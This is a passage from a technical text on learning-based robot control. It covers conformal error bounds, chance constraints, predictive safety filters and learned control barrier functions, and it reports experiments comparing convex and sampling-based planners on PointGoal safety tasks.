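Someone has to supply the error bound, such as the 0.1 in the cart example. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the bounds that different learned models can provide. Linear regression can bound the error in the model's coefficients. Neural networks can provide a firm bound if there is a limit on how quickly their outputs change. Bayesian linear regression provides probabilities, but these are overconfident if the assumed form of the model is wrong.

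A chance constraint allows violations with a small probability. Suppose the pushes on the cart follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. With the same feedback, the cart's deviation from the plan settles to a standard deviation of 0.058. To keep the cart below 1 with 95% probability at any given step, the plan must stay below about 0.91. Staying below 1 for all 20 steps with 95% probability is a stricter requirement. Allowing a 0.25% chance of violation at each step is enough to meet this requirement, and it lowers the plan's limit to 0.84.

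These figures are only as accurate as the assumed distribution. Normally distributed noise is also unbounded, so a rare, large disturbance can leave the planner with no plan that satisfies the constraints. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023) therefore guarantees recursive feasibility only with a chosen probability.

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. One version works as follows:

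1. Set aside $n$ recorded steps that played no part in training.
2. Compute the size of the model's prediction error on each.
3. To cover a new error with probability $1-\delta$, use the error ranked $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ from the smallest.

With 99 recorded steps and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If the new error comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the bound at least 95% of the time. Formally, the errors must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

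A designer can cover a whole plan by dividing the permitted failure rate among its steps, as *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes before turning to tighter methods. Covering 20 steps with 95% probability then requires at least 399 recorded steps. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of recorded steps, so the method gives no finite bound.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, combine these tools in a planner that works from images. They train a variant of LeWorldModel and use conformal prediction to bound its errors in latent space. The planner builds a tube from those bounds and must keep the whole tube inside a region that contains most of the calibration data.

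The constraint is also learned. A classifier gives high scores to safe latent states, and the team sets the safety threshold using images of known violations. If they permit a 5% error rate, about 5% of images of violations still pass as safe. They report that the method is safer and reaches more goals than earlier methods.

### The planner changes the data

The guarantee in *Pixels to Proofs* assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues try to make this plausible by recording varied starts and goals. But a planner chooses actions based on their predicted results, so the steps it takes may differ from the recorded ones. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) points out that changing how actions are chosen also changes the distribution of errors that calibration must cover, even if the model stays the same.

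A conformal bound can fail badly when the planner leaves the region covered by the calibration data. In the first section's example of a point on a line, if the calibration data cover positions up to $x=2$, every recorded error in the learned cost is zero, so the bound is zero too. The three-step planner then goes to $x=3$, where the error is $-5$.

Selecting the plan with the lowest predicted cost is a problem even when all the states are familiar. Among hundreds of candidates, the bound on the cost error will probably fail for at least one, and the planner may choose that plan because the error makes its cost look low.

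One remedy is to widen the bound enough to cover a limited change in the data. If the change moves at most 3% of the probability, a bound calibrated to cover 98% of the old errors still covers at least 95% of the new ones. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses this kind of correction, but the designer must know how large the change can be.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead updates the controller between episodes and limits how much each update can increase the model error. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) address changes in the robot's surroundings. They use a generative model of the environment and widen the bounds to allow for that model's errors.

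### Overriding a learned planner

A safety filter leaves the learned planner unchanged and checks each action before the robot executes it. The predictive safety filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) looks for a backup plan that starts with the proposed action, stays within tightened limits and ends in a safe set. If such a plan exists, the robot can take the action. Otherwise the filter changes the action as little as it can to obtain one. If it finds no new backup plan, the robot follows the previous one to the safe set.

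Suppose a filter keeps the point on the line at or below $x=2$, where the data end. The filter does not change the plan, so the three-step planner still aims for $x=3$. The point passes the goal at $x=1$ and reaches $x=2$, where the filter replaces every further move with zero. The point stays there, at a true cost of 1 instead of 4. If the designer gave the same limit to the planner, it would search only where the learned cost is correct, and the point would stop at the goal.

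*Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds conditions that also make the filtered system settle at a target or follow a reference path. A filter also depends on its own model, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small deviations from that model can make the filter fail. Their method permits temporary constraint violations at a penalty, so the planning problem always has a solution, and it brings the system back to states where the original filter works.

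### A learned constraint inside the planner

Younger tests what happens when a planner learns its dynamics, reward, value function and safety constraint from recorded data alone. The constraint is a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach danger. A network predicts the distance $d$ to the nearest hazard, and $h=d-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. Each planned step must satisfy

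$$h(z_{k+1}) \ge 0.95\,h(z_k).$$

With a margin of 0.2 metres, a robot 1 metre from a hazard has $h=0.8$ and may move at most 4 cm closer in the next step. At 0.4 metres, the limit is 1 cm.

The planner uses sequential convex programming, starting from a plan found by a small MPPI search. Smooth activation functions and limits on the networks' weights keep the linear approximations close to the networks, but they do not limit how much the networks can differ from the real system.

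In both simulated tasks, a small robot has to reach a series of goals, and an episode ends at the first violation. PointGoal1 has eight hazards, and PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases that the robot must not touch. Younger gave MPPI and CEM the same constraint and about the same computing time, enough for 128 times as many samples as the small starting search.

#### Violations

In the main comparison, the convex planner broke a constraint in 21% of episodes, and each of the two sampling planners did so in 25%. The difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the comparison included all six trained models. The sampled start clearly mattered, because without it the convex planner failed in 58% of episodes.

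Widening the margin on PointGoal1 cut violations from 57% with no margin to 7% at 0.5 metres, but the average return fell from its peak of 1.9 to 0.6. On PointGoal2, violations fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5. PointGoal2 has many obstacles, so a wide margin often left no acceptable plan nearby. At 0.5 metres, in 26% of steps, the solver converged to a plan that still broke the learned constraint.

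Between 93% and 98% of violations followed a plan that already failed the learned constraint, but the planners had no backup for such cases. When a plan met the constraint, a violation occurred within the next ten steps only about once in 2,000 steps.

In the violations that came without a warning, the learned constraint itself was wrong. With 512 samples per round, MPPI had 5 of these and CEM had 6, in 720 episodes each. With the larger sample, MPPI had 7 and CEM had 13. The increase is consistent with a harder search exploiting errors in the learned constraint, but the counts are too small to confirm this.

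#### Returns and optimism

On PointGoal1 with a 0.2-metre margin and a ten-step horizon, the convex planner's return did not differ clearly from those of the two sampling planners. At longer horizons, it achieved higher returns than both when all three had equal computing time. The table gives average returns on the same task; the equal-time returns are derived from the reported differences.

| Horizon | Convex planner | MPPI, 512 samples | MPPI, equal time | CEM, 512 samples | CEM, equal time |
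|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 2.34 | 2.07 | 1.69 | 2.58 | 1.41 |
| 30 steps | 2.26 | 1.59 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.28 |

At 20 steps, CEM with 512 samples did as well as the convex planner and much better than CEM with 95,040 samples. The convex planner appeared better there largely because it was compared with samplers that did worse when they drew more samples. Each average covers only 30 episodes, so this pattern needs to be tested on more.

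Optimism was about 2 for every planner, roughly a good average return for an entire episode. Some of this is expected, because the value function was trained to estimate the return of the better actions in the data. Optimism rose with the horizon, ranging across planners from 2.05 to 2.19 at ten steps, from 2.20 to 2.44 at 20 and from 2.41 to 2.56 at 30. The convex planner without a sampled start was the least optimistic at ten steps and the most optimistic at the longer horizons. With a sampled start, it was no more optimistic than MPPI or CEM, except for an insignificant difference of 0.02 at 30 steps. Each horizon had its own trained model, so the horizon may not be the only cause of the rise.

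The solver also certifies a plan when it meets the constraint and no small change would improve it. On PointGoal1 with no margin, the solver certified 97% of steps, yet 57% of episodes ended in a violation. The certificate applies to the learned model, so a plan can be optimal under that model and still hit a hazard.

### Stability around the wrong goal

A robust controller can satisfy every guarantee in its proof while minimising the wrong cost. Suppose the point on the line is subject to the same pushes as the cart and uses the same feedback, and its limits allow positions up to 4. A planner that targets the false minimum at $x=3$ will keep the point within 0.2 of it, where the true cost is between 3.24 and 4.84. The point stays within its limits, and better feedback would only hold it closer to the false minimum.

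A learned constraint adds a second way to fail, because the planner searches all the plans that the constraint allows, including any it wrongly allows. In tests by Khattar and colleagues, a predicted safety check let more unsafe actions through as the number of candidates grew.

Min-max planning can also account for errors in the learned cost, but only if the error bound varies from plan to plan. If the designer knows only that the learned cost $\hat{C}$ is within $b$ of the true cost everywhere, the worst case for every plan is $\hat{C}+b$, so the planner makes the same choice as it would with $\hat{C}$ alone. A bound of zero up to $x=2$ and 5 beyond it would raise the worst-case cost at $x=3$ from $-1$ to 4 and keep the point at the goal. With 0.5 instead of 5, the planner would still send the point to the false minimum, and the designer can't tell which bound is right from data at positions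 up to $x=2$.
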